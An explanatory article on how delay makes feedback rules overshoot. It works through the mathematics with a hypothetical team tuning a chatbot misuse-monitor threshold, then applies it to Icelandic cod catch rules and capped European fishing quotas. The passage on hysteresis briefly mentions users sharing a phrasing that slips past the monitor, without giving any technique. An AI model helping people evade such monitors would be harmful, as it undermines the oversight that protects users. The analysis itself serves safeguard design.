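# Delay and oscillation in feedback rules that govern AI behavior

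## How delay makes a feedback rule overshoot

A feedback rule adjusts a constraint according to a measurement of the thing it constrains. A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to the temperature of the room. A fisheries agency sets the year's catch limit from an estimate of the fish stock. Engineers training AI models sometimes raise or lower the penalty for breaking a safety limit according to the measured breaches (they call this adjustable penalty a Lagrange multiplier). A company that has released a model can tighten or loosen its safeguards according to its monitoring results.

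Measuring a quantity and acting on the measurement both take time, so a correction is based on old figures by the time it takes effect. If the correction is too large given the delay, the quantity overshoots its target. The rule then corrects in the other direction, again using old figures, and the quantity can swing around the target for a long time. This can happen without anyone making a mistake and without any outside disturbance beyond the initial deviation from the target.

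Control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies feedback, has exact results on when delay causes overshoot. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) should adopt control theory's formal tools, including stability analysis and methods that tolerate errors in the model of the system. Perrier objects that much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, which makes its results hard to generalise or compare. The paper is a position paper illustrated with a toy linear model, so it is not evidence that the tools will work on something as irregular as a language model. They are far easier to apply to a rule that adjusts one number in response to another.

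### An alarm threshold that moves every week

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with an automatic monitor that scores every conversation for signs of misuse and blocks any that score above an alarm threshold. Reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that got through and count the violations. The safety team aims for 20 violations per thousand conversations reviewed. A real team might want far fewer, but this number keeps the arithmetic simple. Lowering the threshold would reduce violations but also cause more false refusals (blocked legitimate requests).

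Each Monday the team looks at the latest reviewed rate and moves the threshold. The reviewed rate is the signal, 20 per thousand is the target, and the difference between them is the error. The lag is the time from a change in the system until the rule's response takes effect. Here it includes the time taken to draw the sample, read it, hold the meeting and roll out the new setting.

Gain is how much the controlled quantity moves per step for each unit of measured error. For example, if lowering the threshold by one point removes two violations per thousand, and the team lowers it by a quarter point for every excess violation per thousand, then each week's step removes half of the measured excess and the gain is 0.5. The team chose the quarter point, but the effect of each point also depends on users' habits. If those habits change so that one point removes three violations per thousand,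 the gain rises to 0.75 even though nobody has edited the rule.

A cap on change and a dead band can also soften such a rule. The cap limits how far the threshold may move in one step. The dead band is either a range of errors in which the team does nothing or a gap between the level that triggers tightening and the level that permits loosening.

### The delay equation

Write u(t) for the distance from the target at time t, D for the lag, and b for the strength of the correction per unit of time. The simplest rule with a late signal is

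du/dt = −b u(t − D).

The distance to the target shrinks at a rate proportional to what it was a time D earlier. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) explains the effect of this delay with the example of someone under a cold shower. They turn up the hot tap, feel no change because the hot water is still in the pipe, turn it up again and get scalded.

Without a lag, the distance from the target decays smoothly as e^(−bt) and never crosses zero, however strong the correction b is. With a lag D, whether the rule overshoots depends on the product bD. If the error starts out steady, bD is the fraction of it that the rule removes before the signal reflects any of the correction.

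Smooth decay has the form u = e^(−rt) with r positive. Substituting this into the equation gives r = b e^(rD), or bD = rD e^(−rD). The right-hand side is x e^(−x) with x = rD, and its maximum is 1/e, at x = 1. So smooth decay is possible only while bD is at most 1/e, about 0.368, and below that level the error shrinks without overshoot.

Above 1/e the solutions swing. At first the swings shrink. The boundary lies where they neither shrink nor grow, so try a pure oscillation, u = e^(iωt):

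iω = −b e^(−iωD) = −b cos(ωD) + i b sin(ωD).

The left side has no real part, so cos(ωD) must be zero, and the smallest solution is ωD = π/2. The imaginary parts then give ω = b, so bD = π/2, or about 1.571. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies the equation to simulated agents facing delayed punishment, derives the boundary in this way, and proves that the swings start to grow as the lag passes it. Budd's plots show the three kinds of behavior at bD = 0.25, 1 and 2.

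The derivation also gives the period of the oscillation, which at the boundary is 2π/ω = 4D. The signal is therefore a quarter of a cycle old and shows the largest error when the true error is zero, so the rule corrects most strongly when no correction is needed.

Overshoot depends only on the product of the correction's strength and the lag, so increasing either can cause the same problem. Frank (2018) notes in *Control Theory Tutorial* that a high-gain system, which moves fast toward its target, needs less lag to become unstable, and advises leaving a wide margin when delays are unknown.

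The range of safe gains depends partly on whether the lag is constant, and in review queues it rarely is. *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations* (Stavroulakis and Braverman, 2020) studies the same equation with a gain and a lag that may vary over time, even in jumps. The error still dies out as long as the gain, added up over the lag, stays below 3/2, and no larger limit works for every pattern of variation. This is less than five percent below the constant-lag limit of π/2, so variation by itself narrows the safe range only slightly. The bigger problem is that the longest lag now sets the limit, so a gain tuned to the average delay may be too high.

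### The weekly rule, week by week

A team that meets on Mondays corrects in steps. If x(t) is the error in week t and the report on the table is d weeks old, the rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−d),

with K for the gain. The boundary comes out much as before. Put x(t) = z^t, which gives K = z^d (1 − z), and look for a steady oscillation, z = e^(iω). The size of the right-hand side is 2 sin(ω/2), and it is a positive real number for the first time when ω = π/(2d+1). The swings therefore shrink while K is below

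2 sin(π / (2(2d+1))).

*Stability of a delay difference system* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this limit to a 1976 paper by Levin and May. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) proves an equivalent cosine form as part of a result for two linked quantities. The cosine form also covers the case of no lag.

A feedback rule starts to overshoot at a lower gain than the one that makes it unstable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control*, a course chapter about turning a motor to a set angle with a slow sensor, calculates this limit for two steps of lag. The curve z³ − z² has a local minimum of −4/27, so above a gain of 4/27 the smooth solutions disappear and the motor's arm oscillates. The same calculation works for other lags.

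| Lag (weeks) | Largest gain without overshoot | Gain at which swings stop shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.347 |

The first weeks of lag cause most of the damage. A team with same-week reports could correct the whole measured error at every meeting, but if the reports were two weeks old, the same policy would make the violation rate swing more and more widely.

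Now suppose d = 2 and the violation rate has been 30 per thousand for some time, when it should be 20. One unit of error is ten violations per thousand, so the starting error is 1.

| Week | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 0.61 | −0.75 | −1.31 |
| 5 | 0.53 | −0.75 | −1.03 |
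| 6 | 0.46 | −0.50 | −0.26 |
| 7 | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

With a gain of 0.5, the team hits its target exactly in week 2 but does not know it, because the latest report dates from week 0 and still shows the full error. So the team tightens again. In week 3 the report shows an error of 0.5, and the team tightens once more. The first report to show that the rate has fallen too far arrives in week 5. The team then loosens, and overshoots in the other direction. Each swing is roughly three quarters the size of the one before.

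At 0.7 the peaks grow, from 1.31 to 1.56 to 1.82. They cannot grow forever, because a violation rate cannot fall below zero and a threshold has a strictest and a loosest setting. In practice the team would end up swinging the threshold between extremes.

The gain of 0.1 is the smallest of the three, but it settles fastest. Its error falls below a tenth of the starting value in week 17 and stays there, while the rule with a gain of 0.5 takes until week 38 to do the same. MIT OpenCourseWare notes, though, that a system with a very small gain is stable but gets hardly any benefit from feedback. The same chapter shows that a small increase in delay can make a well-chosen gain overshoot. A gain of 1/4 is ideal with one step of lag and roughly halves the error each step, but with one more step of lag the arm overshoots and its swings shrink by only about 23 percent a step.

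Capping how far the threshold can move the rate each week reduces the first overshoot. With a cap of 0.2 units a week, the rule with K = 0.5 reaches the target in week 5 instead of week 2 and overshoots by 0.3 instead of 0.75. But the cap does not affect small corrections, so it cannot stabilise a rule whose gain is too high. With K = 0.7 and the same cap, the rate settles into a permanent ten-week cycle between 0.34 above the target and 0.34 below it.

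A better remedy, if the team knows enough to use it, is to account for corrections already under way. Engineers call the standard version a Smith predictor, which Frank describes as a way to estimate the current output from the inputs already sent. In the weekly example, the team would record its last two moves and subtract their expected effect from the old report. If the expected effect is right, a gain of 0.5 halves the error every week with no overshoot. If each move has 1.5 times the expected effect, the error overshoots by about 0.31 and then returns. Without the subtraction, the same mistake would raise the real gain to 0.75 and make the swings grow.

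### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Most industrial controllers combine up to three responses. In the notation of Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, the control setting is

k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt,

where e is the error. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on the error's rate of change, which serves as a forecast.

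A proportional term alone usually stops short of the target, because its correction shrinks to zero as the error does. In a test system that Åström and Murray use, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50, 33 and 17 percent of the requested change undone. Raising the gain also makes the response oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 the system is unstable.

An integral term, which sums past errors, removes the shortfall. The sum and the setting keep changing as long as any error remains, so the system can settle only where the measured error is zero. The weekly threshold rule is a form of integral control because each move is proportional to the error and the threshold is the sum of all past moves.

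A rule that acts on a running sum of past errors can also overshoot when its control reaches a limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. The speed error keeps adding to the sum while the throttle is fully open. When the car gets back to its set speed, 25 seconds into the simulation, the sum is still large enough to hold the throttle fully open, so the car runs well over its set speed before settling at about 40 seconds. Engineers call this windup. A safety team could cause the same problem with a spreadsheet that keeps adding up excess violations after the threshold has reached its strictest setting. The threshold would then stay there for weeks after the wave of misuse had passed. Windup can be prevented by not letting the sum grow while the control is at its limit. It causes overshoot even when the signal has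 no delay, so overshoot alone doesn't prove that the signal is delayed.

Åström and Murray report that the derivative term, which extrapolates the trend, has little effect on processes dominated by delay and amplifies measurement noise. In a survey they cite of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, only 3.7 percent of the controllers used all three terms. In the weekly example, the derivative term does harm. If the team with K = 0.5 extends the latest reported trend two weeks forward to make up for the two-week lag, the error is back at 1.0 in week 6 and at −1.3 in week 10. The trend in the old reports comes from the team's own earlier moves, so extending it gives the wrong direction as soon as those moves change.

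The oldest recipe for choosing the gain, which Ziegler and Nichols published in the 1940s, is to raise a proportional gain until the system oscillates steadily and then use half of that critical gain. Åström and Murray say the resulting controllers lack robustness, and in the weekly example, half of the critical gain of 0.618 would still overshoot. A safety team would not want to make live safeguards oscillate to find the critical gain, but it can look for it in a closed-loop test, which simulates the system, the measurement and the rule together, before anyone adopts the rule.

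### Oscillation, hysteresis and dead band

Three different things can leave a safeguard and the violation rate out of step, and people often mix them up.

The kind of oscillation described so far comes from the rule rather than from the system it governs. For any fixed threshold, the violation rate would settle at one definite level.

A system has hysteresis when undoing a cause does not undo its effect. For example, if the team loosens the threshold for a month, users may discover and share a phrasing that gets past the monitor. Restoring the old threshold does not make them forget the phrasing, so the rate stays above its old level. To bring it down, the team needs a stricter setting than before, which causes more false refusals.

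A dead band is a range of small errors that a rule is designed to ignore, so that it doesn't keep correcting for them. Engineers also use the word hysteresis for this kind of gap, such as the one between a thermostat's on and off temperatures, which can be confusing because nothing irreversible happens in the room. If the team with K = 0.5 ignores every reported error smaller than 0.2, the first overshoot is as large as before, but the rate stops swinging in week 19. It then stays 0.16 units off target, because the rule ignores an error that small.

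Freezing the threshold for much longer than the lag is a simple way to tell the cases apart. The swings will stop if the rule was causing them and continue if the cause is external, perhaps school terms or a product's release dates. If the rate settles at a different level than the same threshold used to produce, the system has changed, and hysteresis is one possible explanation. Identifying a dead band takes no experiment because it is written into the rule.

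The three can also occur together. An oscillation that would otherwise have died out harmlessly may keep the threshold high enough for long enough, during a loose phase, to trigger a change that does not reverse. The size of the first overshoot can therefore matter more than whether the swings eventually shrink.

### Noise and bias in the signal

A late signal is accurate for an earlier time, a noisy signal is randomly too high or too low, and a biased signal is wrong in the same direction every time. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

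If reviewers read 1,000 conversations each week and the true rate is exactly 20 per thousand, sampling noise alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 4.4. In roughly one week out of three, the report will be off by five or more, and with a gain of 0.5 the team will respond by moving the rate by at least 2.5. A rule close to its stability limit recovers slowly from any disturbance, so these needless moves keep the rate swinging after the original error has gone.

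Averaging four weeks of reports halves the random error, but it also raises the average age of the reports from two weeks to three and a half. MathWorks' *Control Systems in Practice Part 4*, a tutorial on time delay, warns that filtering out noise adds lag. Repeating the boundary calculation with the four-week average gives a stability limit of 0.43 instead of 0.618. A team running at 0.5, whose swings had been slowly dying away, would see them grow after it switched to the average. Reviewing four times as many conversations each week would reduce the noise by the same amount without adding lag, provided that the reviewers can keep up.

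Measurement bias does not cause swings, and a well-tuned rule will hide it. An integral rule brings the measured error to zero, which leaves the true quantity off target if the measurement is biased. Suppose the target is 20 violations per thousand and reviewers miss one violation in four. A reported rate of 20 then corresponds to a true rate of nearly 27, and the team will hold the system there week after week while its reports show the rate on target. Neither faster reviewing nor a smaller gain helps. The team has to check the reviewers against something else, such as a second, slower reading of part of the sample.

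## Icelandic cod: a catch rule revised after its signal proved wrong

In 1995 Iceland became one of the first countries to set the catch limit for a sea fish by formula, starting with cod. The weak point has been the stock estimate used in the formula. In the late 1990s scientists greatly overestimated the stock, and in the worst year the fleet took 40 percent of it under a rule meant to take 25 percent.

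### From the survey to the catch

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. The limit for one fishing year is the total allowable catch, or TAC. Governments adopt such rules partly to protect the limit from short-term interests. ICEIDA's *Management strategy and harvest control rules*, the Icelandic government's account of its policy, lists this aim first.

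The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute (MFRI) estimates the size of the cod stock. Ships tow nets in a survey that Iceland has run every March since 1985, and staff read the ages of sampled fish from their ear bones. A computer model uses the survey results and recorded catches to estimate how many cod of each age were alive. The rule uses the reference biomass, which is the total weight of cod aged four and over at the start of the year. The ministry sets the total allowable catch (TAC) and divides it among vessels as quotas.

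The Fishing Daily's *Icelandic Fishing Fees Challenged Over Flawed Price Calculations* (2026) gives the survey dates for the latest limit, and MFRI's *COD Gadus morhua* (2026) gives the date of the advice.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Moment the biomass estimate refers to | 1 January 2026 |
| Spring survey | 25 February to 23 March 2026 |
| Advice on the limit | 12 June 2026 |
| Fishing under the limit | 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 |
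| First spring survey after all of that fishing | March 2028 |

Fishers land about a third of a year's catch limit by December and the rest over the following eight months. The average fish is therefore caught about 14 months after the date of the estimate used to set the limit.

The lag is long, but the rule makes only a small correction each year. Under the present rule, 100 tonnes more cod raises the annual catch by about 20 tonnes, a gain of 0.2. With the timing above, and ignoring the stock's growth and natural deaths, the biomass would overshoot its target by only about 2 percent of the original error, so delay alone does not explain the rule's problems.

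Errors in the estimate take longer to detect. As a year class (the fish born in one year) ages, scientists can infer more accurately from the catches how many fish it contained, and they revise their figures for earlier years. The best estimate of the 1998 stock became available only well after the fleet had taken that year's catch.

### Twenty-two percent, then 25

Before 1995, ministers often allowed larger catches than scientists advised. For 1992/93 the institute advised 154,000 tonnes, the government allowed 205,000, and the total catch was about 302,000. By then the reference biomass had fallen from 989,000 tonnes in 1987 to 566,000.

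The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the intergovernmental body that reviews the Icelandic assessments, describes the rule's origin in its *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Icelandic Cod HCR Evaluation (AGICOD)* (2010). In 1994 a working group proposed that each new limit should be the mean of the old limit and 22 percent of the reference biomass. The government instead set the limit at 25 percent of the mean of the current year's biomass figure and the forecast for the next year. An Icelandic scientist told Canada's parliament, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that the percentage went up in consultations with stakeholders and politicians.

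The rule seemed to work for a few years, and the limit rose from 155,000 tonnes to 250,000 in 1998/99. Since the rule set the limit at 25 percent of biomass, that limit implies an estimated biomass of a million tonnes. MFRI now estimates that biomass averaged about 733,000 tonnes across 1998 and 1999, so the original estimate was roughly 36 percent too high.

The surveys may have contributed to the error. *Coleraine Assessment of the Icelandic Cod Fishery* (Hilborn, Magnusson and Ernst, 2000) lists the results of three surveys, all of which jumped in 1998. The spring trawl index rose by 20 percent, the autumn index rose by 32 percent, and the net survey nearly doubled. A year later, all three had dropped below their 1997 levels. MFRI now estimates that the biomass fell by 7 percent between the start of 1997 and the start of 1998, so the three surveys could evidently agree and still be wrong.

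A second source of information, the fleet's catch rates, had also become less reliable, partly because of the catch limits themselves. Assessors used these rates as a guide to the size of the stock until 2000. ICES explains that when cod limits began to restrict the fleet after 1993, vessels stopped fishing only for cod and tried to fill their holds with other species. Catch rates then depended on what skippers were trying to catch as well as on the number of cod.

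In 2000 it became clear that the institute had overestimated the stock. Because the rule set the catch at 25 percent of the estimated stock, an estimate that is 36 percent too high allows a catch of 34 percent of the real stock. The harvest rate, which is the catch over roughly the coming fishing year as a share of the biomass in January, reached 40 percent for 2000. Catches above the limit also raised the rate. They exceeded the limit by just under 10 percent on average from 1991, mainly, it seems, because small boats that were limited by fishing days caught more than the authorities had allowed for. The authorities also made no deduction for the catches of foreign vessels.

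### The buffer, the cut and the minister's increase

The rule also had what the Icelandic scientist called "some sort of a buffer", which looks like a 30,000-tonne cap on the yearly change in the catch limit. The limit fell by exactly that amount in 2000 and again in 2001, and rose by the same amount in 2003. The cap cannot have applied earlier, because the limit had risen by 31,000 or 32,000 tonnes in each of three successive years. In 2000 the cap worked against the stock, because the government set the limit at 220,000 tonnes when the advice was 203,000. The 40 percent harvest rate occurred under that limit.

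It is debatable how far the government was still following a rule after that. MFRI writes that limits have followed the rule since its introduction, while ICES concluded that, because of repeated changes, the original rule had not guided short-term decisions since 2000. The figures give ICES some support. In 2006/07, for example, the limit was 193,000 tonnes, while the advice was 178,000.

In 2004 another expert group looked for the share of the cod stock to catch that would earn the most money over the long run. In its model, catching a kilogram of cod costs nearly 40 percent less when the stock doubles, so leaving more fish in the sea is profitable, up to a point. The most profitable share was between 18 and 23 percent, and the group recommended 20.

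The government waited three years, until 2007, when the fisheries minister abandoned the 25 percent rule and cut the limit from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000, as the institute had recommended. The cut of 63,000 tonnes was more than twice what the apparent cap would have allowed. World Fishing reported a bank's estimate that it would cost 16 billion krónur in exports and almost 0.7 percent of GDP.

The cut also cannot have come from averaging with the previous limit of 193,000 tonnes. Twenty percent of the 2007 biomass, as MFRI now estimates it, is about 134,000 tonnes, and the average of the two is about 163,000. ICES wrote in late 2009 that the averaged formula had set the limit for the past three years, but this does not fit the first year.

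For 2008/09 the institute advised a catch of 124,000 tonnes, but the minister kept the limit at 130,000. In January 2009, in the last days of a government brought down by the financial crisis, the minister raised it to 160,000. IntraFish reported that the ministry cited the economic situation and an encouraging autumn survey, and that no Icelandic government had changed a major quota mid-year since the quota system began. FiskerForum's *cod quota raised* put the extra export income at about 10 billion krónur and stressed the country's need for foreign currency.

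The stock seems to have been somewhat healthier than the advice implied. On MFRI's current figures, 20 percent of the 2008 biomass would have been about 135,000 tonnes. That is still well short of 160,000, and the harvest rate for the year was 25.5 percent, so Iceland in effect returned to the old rule for a year.

### Averaging with last year's limit

The plan that the government adopted in 2009, starting with the 2009/10 fishing year, returned to the form that the 1994 group had proposed, but with the lower share:

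next TAC = (this year's TAC + 0.20 × reference biomass) / 2.

Suppose that the biomass has been steady at 1,000 thousand tonnes, with a limit of 200, and then falls to 700 and stays there.

| Year | Biomass (thousand tonnes) | 20% of biomass | TAC | Harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| 1 | 700 | 140 | 170 | 24% |
| 2 | 700 | 140 | 155 | 22% |
| 3 | 700 | 140 | 147.5 | 21% |

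Fishers face a cut of 15 percent in the first year instead of 30, but the fleet takes more than the intended share of a stock that has just shrunk. If the biomass stayed at 700 thousand tonnes, the excess would eventually total 60 thousand tonnes.

Applying the formula to its own earlier results shows where this comes from:

next TAC = 0.20 × (B₀/2 + B₁/4 + B₂/8 + …),

where B₀ is this year's biomass, B₁ last year's, and so on. The average age of the biomass figures behind the limit is one year more than it would be without averaging. In a stock that shrinks by 10 percent every year, the harvest rate settles at 22.5 percent and stays there for as long as the decline lasts. If the stock grows by 10 percent a year the rate is about 18 percent, so the same feature speeds up a recovery.

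Averaging also halves the immediate effect of a bad estimate. If one year's biomass figure is 15 percent too high, the limit rises by 7.5 percent. But if the same error recurs every year, the limit absorbs half of the remaining bias each year and within a few years includes nearly all of it. Averaging carries political decisions into later limits as well. Under the formula, the minister's extra 30,000 tonnes would add 15,000 to the next limit and 7,500 to the one after.

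MFRI's documents differ on whether the averaging applies when the spawning stock (the weight of mature fish) is below 220,000 tonnes. Below that level, the harvest rate drops in proportion. MFRI's technical report on the 2026 assessment also suspends the averaging, while the formula in its advice keeps it. With a spawning stock of 110,000 tonnes, a reference biomass of 500,000 tonnes and a previous limit of 150,000 tonnes, the new limit would be 50,000 tonnes under the technical report and 100,000 tonnes under the advice. By current estimates, the spawning stock has been above 220,000 tonnes every year since 2008, so nobody has had to choose between the two versions.

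### The 2009 evaluation

In May 2009 the government asked ICES to test the new rule. The rule was meant to give a probability of more than 95 percent that the spawning stock in 2015 would exceed its size at the time, estimated at 220,000 tonnes. ICES's *Icelandic request on evaluation of Icelandic cod management plan* (2010) interpreted this as growth relative to 2009, because later assessments might change the 220,000 estimate. That was sensible, since MFRI now estimates the 2009 stock at 236,000 tonnes.

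The test was a closed-loop simulation of the cod fishery, run 2,000 times. Recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock) and fish weight varied at random. The error in the biomass estimate had a standard deviation of about 15 percent and a year-to-year correlation of 0.45, so an overestimate one year made another more likely the next. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the spawning stock grew by 2015.

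| Harvest rate | Recruitment stays low | Recruitment improves |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 99 | 100 |
| 20% | 96 | 99 |
| 22% | 90 | 97 |
| 23% | 84 | 95 |
| 24% | 74 | 92 |
| 25% | 65 | 87 |

So the 20 percent rule passed, but by a narrow margin if recruitment stayed low. ICES warned that there was "little tolerance for deviations from the assumptions".

Two of those assumptions look optimistic. The simulated fleet always caught exactly its limit, which the real fleet had rarely done. It is also unclear whether the simulation allowed for bias in the estimates. ICES's formal answer lists a bias of 10 percent among the inputs, but the working group that did the analysis reports a historical bias of about 8 percent and says it left this out, in the "hope/belief" that longer survey series would reduce it. If the working group's account is right, the omission matters, because an 8 percent overestimate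 combined with a 10 percent excess catch turns a 20 percent rule into a 23.8 percent one, for which the probability in the low-recruitment column is about 76 percent.

The simulation also drew its estimation errors from a fixed distribution instead of running the actual assessment model on simulated survey data. It therefore could not reproduce a failure like the one in 1998, when the data and the model went wrong together. ICES acknowledged that this shortcut probably understated the errors.

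### Another overestimate, and the stock in 2026

In a further revision, ICES's *Workshop on the re-evaluation of management plan for the Icelandic cod stock* (2021) replaced the assessment model's assumption that survey catches of cod aged six to nine rise in proportion to their numbers. The estimate of the 2020 reference biomass fell by 20 percent as a result. The workshop also retested the rule, this time with runs of overestimates and underestimates modelled on the historical ones, and still found it precautionary.

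MFRI's *ÞORSKUR* (2021) shows that averaging roughly halved the cut. Twenty percent of the new biomass figure was 188,000 tonnes, which would have cut the previous limit of 256,593 tonnes by 27 percent. The averaging formula gave 222,373 tonnes, a cut of 13 percent, which meant a harvest rate of nearly 24 percent by the estimates of the time.

In hindsight that limit was about right. More six-year-old cod than expected had turned up in 2021, probably from Greenland, and once MFRI added them to the model, its estimate of the 2021 biomass rose from 941,000 tonnes to 1,126,000. Twenty percent of that is 225,000 tonnes. The averaging had, by luck, offset an underestimate that nobody knew about, but this still shows that responding faster to a revised signal is not always better.

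The June 2026 assessment puts the reference biomass at 997,633 tonnes, down from a peak of 1.23 million in 2016. The harvest rate for 2025 is 0.198, although MFRI cautions that the true figure may be closer to 0.21. Rates were above the 0.20 target before 2022 and have stayed close to it since. The limit for 2026/27 is 201,674 tonnes, the mean of the previous limit (203,822) and 20 percent of the biomass (199,527). In its *advisory recommendations for the upcoming fishing year*, MFRI expects no increase for two to three years. The year classes now entering the reference biomass are weak, and the fish are light for their age, probably because capelin, a small fish that cod eat, has been scarce.

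### How much of the recovery the rule explains

The spawning stock grew from about 204,000 tonnes in 2007 to 532,000 in 2017, while some other depleted cod stocks have not had a comparable recovery. It was still above 370,000 in 2026. The recovery looked larger at first than it does now. A 2014 certification report, Iceland Responsible Fisheries' *FAO‐Based Icelandic RFM Program*, gave the 2013 spawning stock as 478,000 tonnes, but MFRI now puts it at 387,000.

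MFRI attributes the growth of the spawning stock mainly to the lower harvest rate, and the case for this is strong. The fish lived longer, while recruitment barely changed. MFRI estimates that an average of 136 million three-year-olds joined the stock each year from 1998 to 2007, and 141 million from 2008 to 2017. It assumes that about 18 percent of cod die of natural causes each year. If the fleet takes 35 percent of the survivors each year, about 4 fish in 100 are alive after five years, compared with about 12 if it takes 20 percent. Migration also helped a little, as the certification report mentions an influx in 2009 that enlarged one year class by about a fifth.

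The harvest rate fell only partly because the rule's nominal share was cut. From 1995 to 2006, the nominal share was 25 percent and the actual rate averaged 31 percent. From 2007 to 2025, the nominal share was 20 percent and the actual rate averaged 22 percent, the rate the working group had proposed in 1994. If the actual rate had continued to exceed the nominal share by the same proportion, a 20 percent rule would have produced a rate of about 25 percent. By this rough calculation, the lower share accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The rest came from better estimates, catches closer to the limit, and, from 2010 onwards, ministers setting almost exactly the limit that scientists advised.

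The largest step, the 2007 cut, came from a minister's decision to drop the existing rule. The new formula, which uses averaging, would have made that cut only about half as deep. ICES's simulations suggest that actually harvesting at 25 percent would probably have let the stock grow, with odds of about two to one even if recruitment stayed low. Iceland never tested this, because the actual rate stayed above 25 percent throughout the twelve years of the 25 percent rule.

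## Late counts and capped quota changes in fishing and hunting

Delay did little harm to Iceland's cod rule, which made small corrections. For many other European quotas, scientists worked out each year the catch that would bring fishing to its target level at once, so the advised quota could jump from one year to the next. The fishing industry complained that it could not plan, and the European Commission asked scientists whether capping the yearly change would help. They tested caps on simulated stocks and found that a tight cap steadied the quota from year to year but often made the swings over decades longer and larger.

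### A simulated stock, a simulated survey and the rule

A closed-loop test uses a simulated stock, called the operating model, in place of the real one. The program measures this stock with errors like those in real surveys and catch records. The rule uses only these measurements to estimate the stock and set a quota, and the simulated fleet takes that quota from the simulated stock before the next year begins. Because the researchers know the stock's true size, they can see when the rule is acting on a wrong or outdated figure.

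An ordinary fisheries forecast starts from the latest stock estimate and assumes that the estimate is correct and that the fleet will fish at the target rate. It leaves out the feedback, so it cannot show swings that the rule itself causes.

Kell, Pilling and colleagues (2006), in *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks*, ran closed-loop tests on eight stocks. Each run covered 30 years, starting in 2000. Every simulated year, the assessment method that ICES used estimated the stock from past catches and from catch rates that had a random error of about 30 percent. The rule then calculated the catch that would bring fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills the fish in a stock, to the level that ICES considered precautionary. In one treatment, this catch became the total allowable catch (TAC). In the other four, the TAC could rise or fall by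 at most 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent a year. Each treatment had 100 runs.

Fishing mortality rarely matched its target, oscillating around it under every cap on quota changes and with no cap. Tighter caps tended to produce longer and larger swings in catches and in the spawning stock, but the effect varied greatly between stocks.

| Stock | Result |
|---|---|
| North Sea cod | Collapsed at the target rate even without a cap; caps of 10 and 20% widened the swings and delayed the collapse |
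| North Sea haddock | Settled as expected without a cap; caps of 10 and 20% widened the swings |
| North Sea saithe | Settled as expected without a cap; with a 10% cap it overshot its target and later collapsed |
| North Sea whiting | Took longer to settle with caps of 10 and 20% |
| Western Baltic cod | Large swings with or without a cap |
| Eastern Baltic cod | Recovered under every cap, but with lower catches on the way under a 10% cap |
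| Northern and southern hake | Almost no effect, because the quota seldom changed enough to reach the cap |

In the simulation, saithe started with a low quota. As the stock grew, the 10 percent cap on quota changes held the quota below the level the target implied, so the stock grew further. The quota kept rising for years. When poor recruitment later shrank the stock, the cap stopped the quota from falling fast enough.

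A tighter cap on yearly quota changes makes a quota slower to adjust. Suppose a stock halves, so that its quota should halve too. Without a cap, the quota reaches the right level in the first year. It gets there in the second year with a cap of 30 or 40 percent, in the fourth with a cap of 20 percent and in the seventh with a cap of 10 percent. If the right quota is 20 percent of the stock, and the stock stays at half its old size, the excess catch over those years totals 8 percent of the remaining fish under a 30 percent cap and 49 percent under a 10 percent cap. A real stock would keep shrinking in the meantime, so the quota would have to fall further.

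In the weekly threshold example, a cap made the first overshoot smaller. Moving the threshold there changed the violation rate directly, whereas a quota affects only how fast a stock grows or shrinks. The stock keeps shrinking while the quota is falling but still too high.

Late data made the problem worse. ICES had to base its quota advice on data from two years before the quota applied, and the assessment was slow to reflect changes. Kell and colleagues put the total lag at up to five years and blame it for the cycling.

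Their uncapped rule is closer to the scientific advice than to what governments did. Reported catches had mostly changed from year to year by about as little as the tightest cap would have allowed, perhaps because institutions were already smoothing the advice. As in the Icelandic test, the simulated fleet also caught exactly its quota in nearly every case.

### Flatfish and the source of the swings

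In an earlier test on seven stocks of plaice and sole, Kell, Pastoors and colleagues (2005) found that caps of 20 to 40 percent on quota changes had little effect on catches or their stability (*Evaluation of multiple management objectives for Northeast Atlantic flatfish stocks*). One likely reason is that flatfish quotas usually changed by only 10 to 20 percent a year anyway. A 10 percent cap caused slow cycles in some stocks, and it delayed the cuts where fishing was too heavy at the start.

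The flatfish team also tested where the swings came from by removing the assessment and the quota from the simulation and setting fishing mortality directly at its target. Recruitment and growth still varied at random. In the two stocks they show, North Sea plaice and North Sea sole, catches and spawning stock then settled quickly, and some oscillation remained only with a 10 percent cap. So most of the swings came from the management process.

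This comparison removes both measurement error and delay, so it cannot show which mattered more. But the team also ran simulations in which managers knew the exact size of the stock. Some stocks still crashed at fishing levels that were safe according to ordinary forecasts, because quotas lagged behind changes in the stock.

### What a late cut costs

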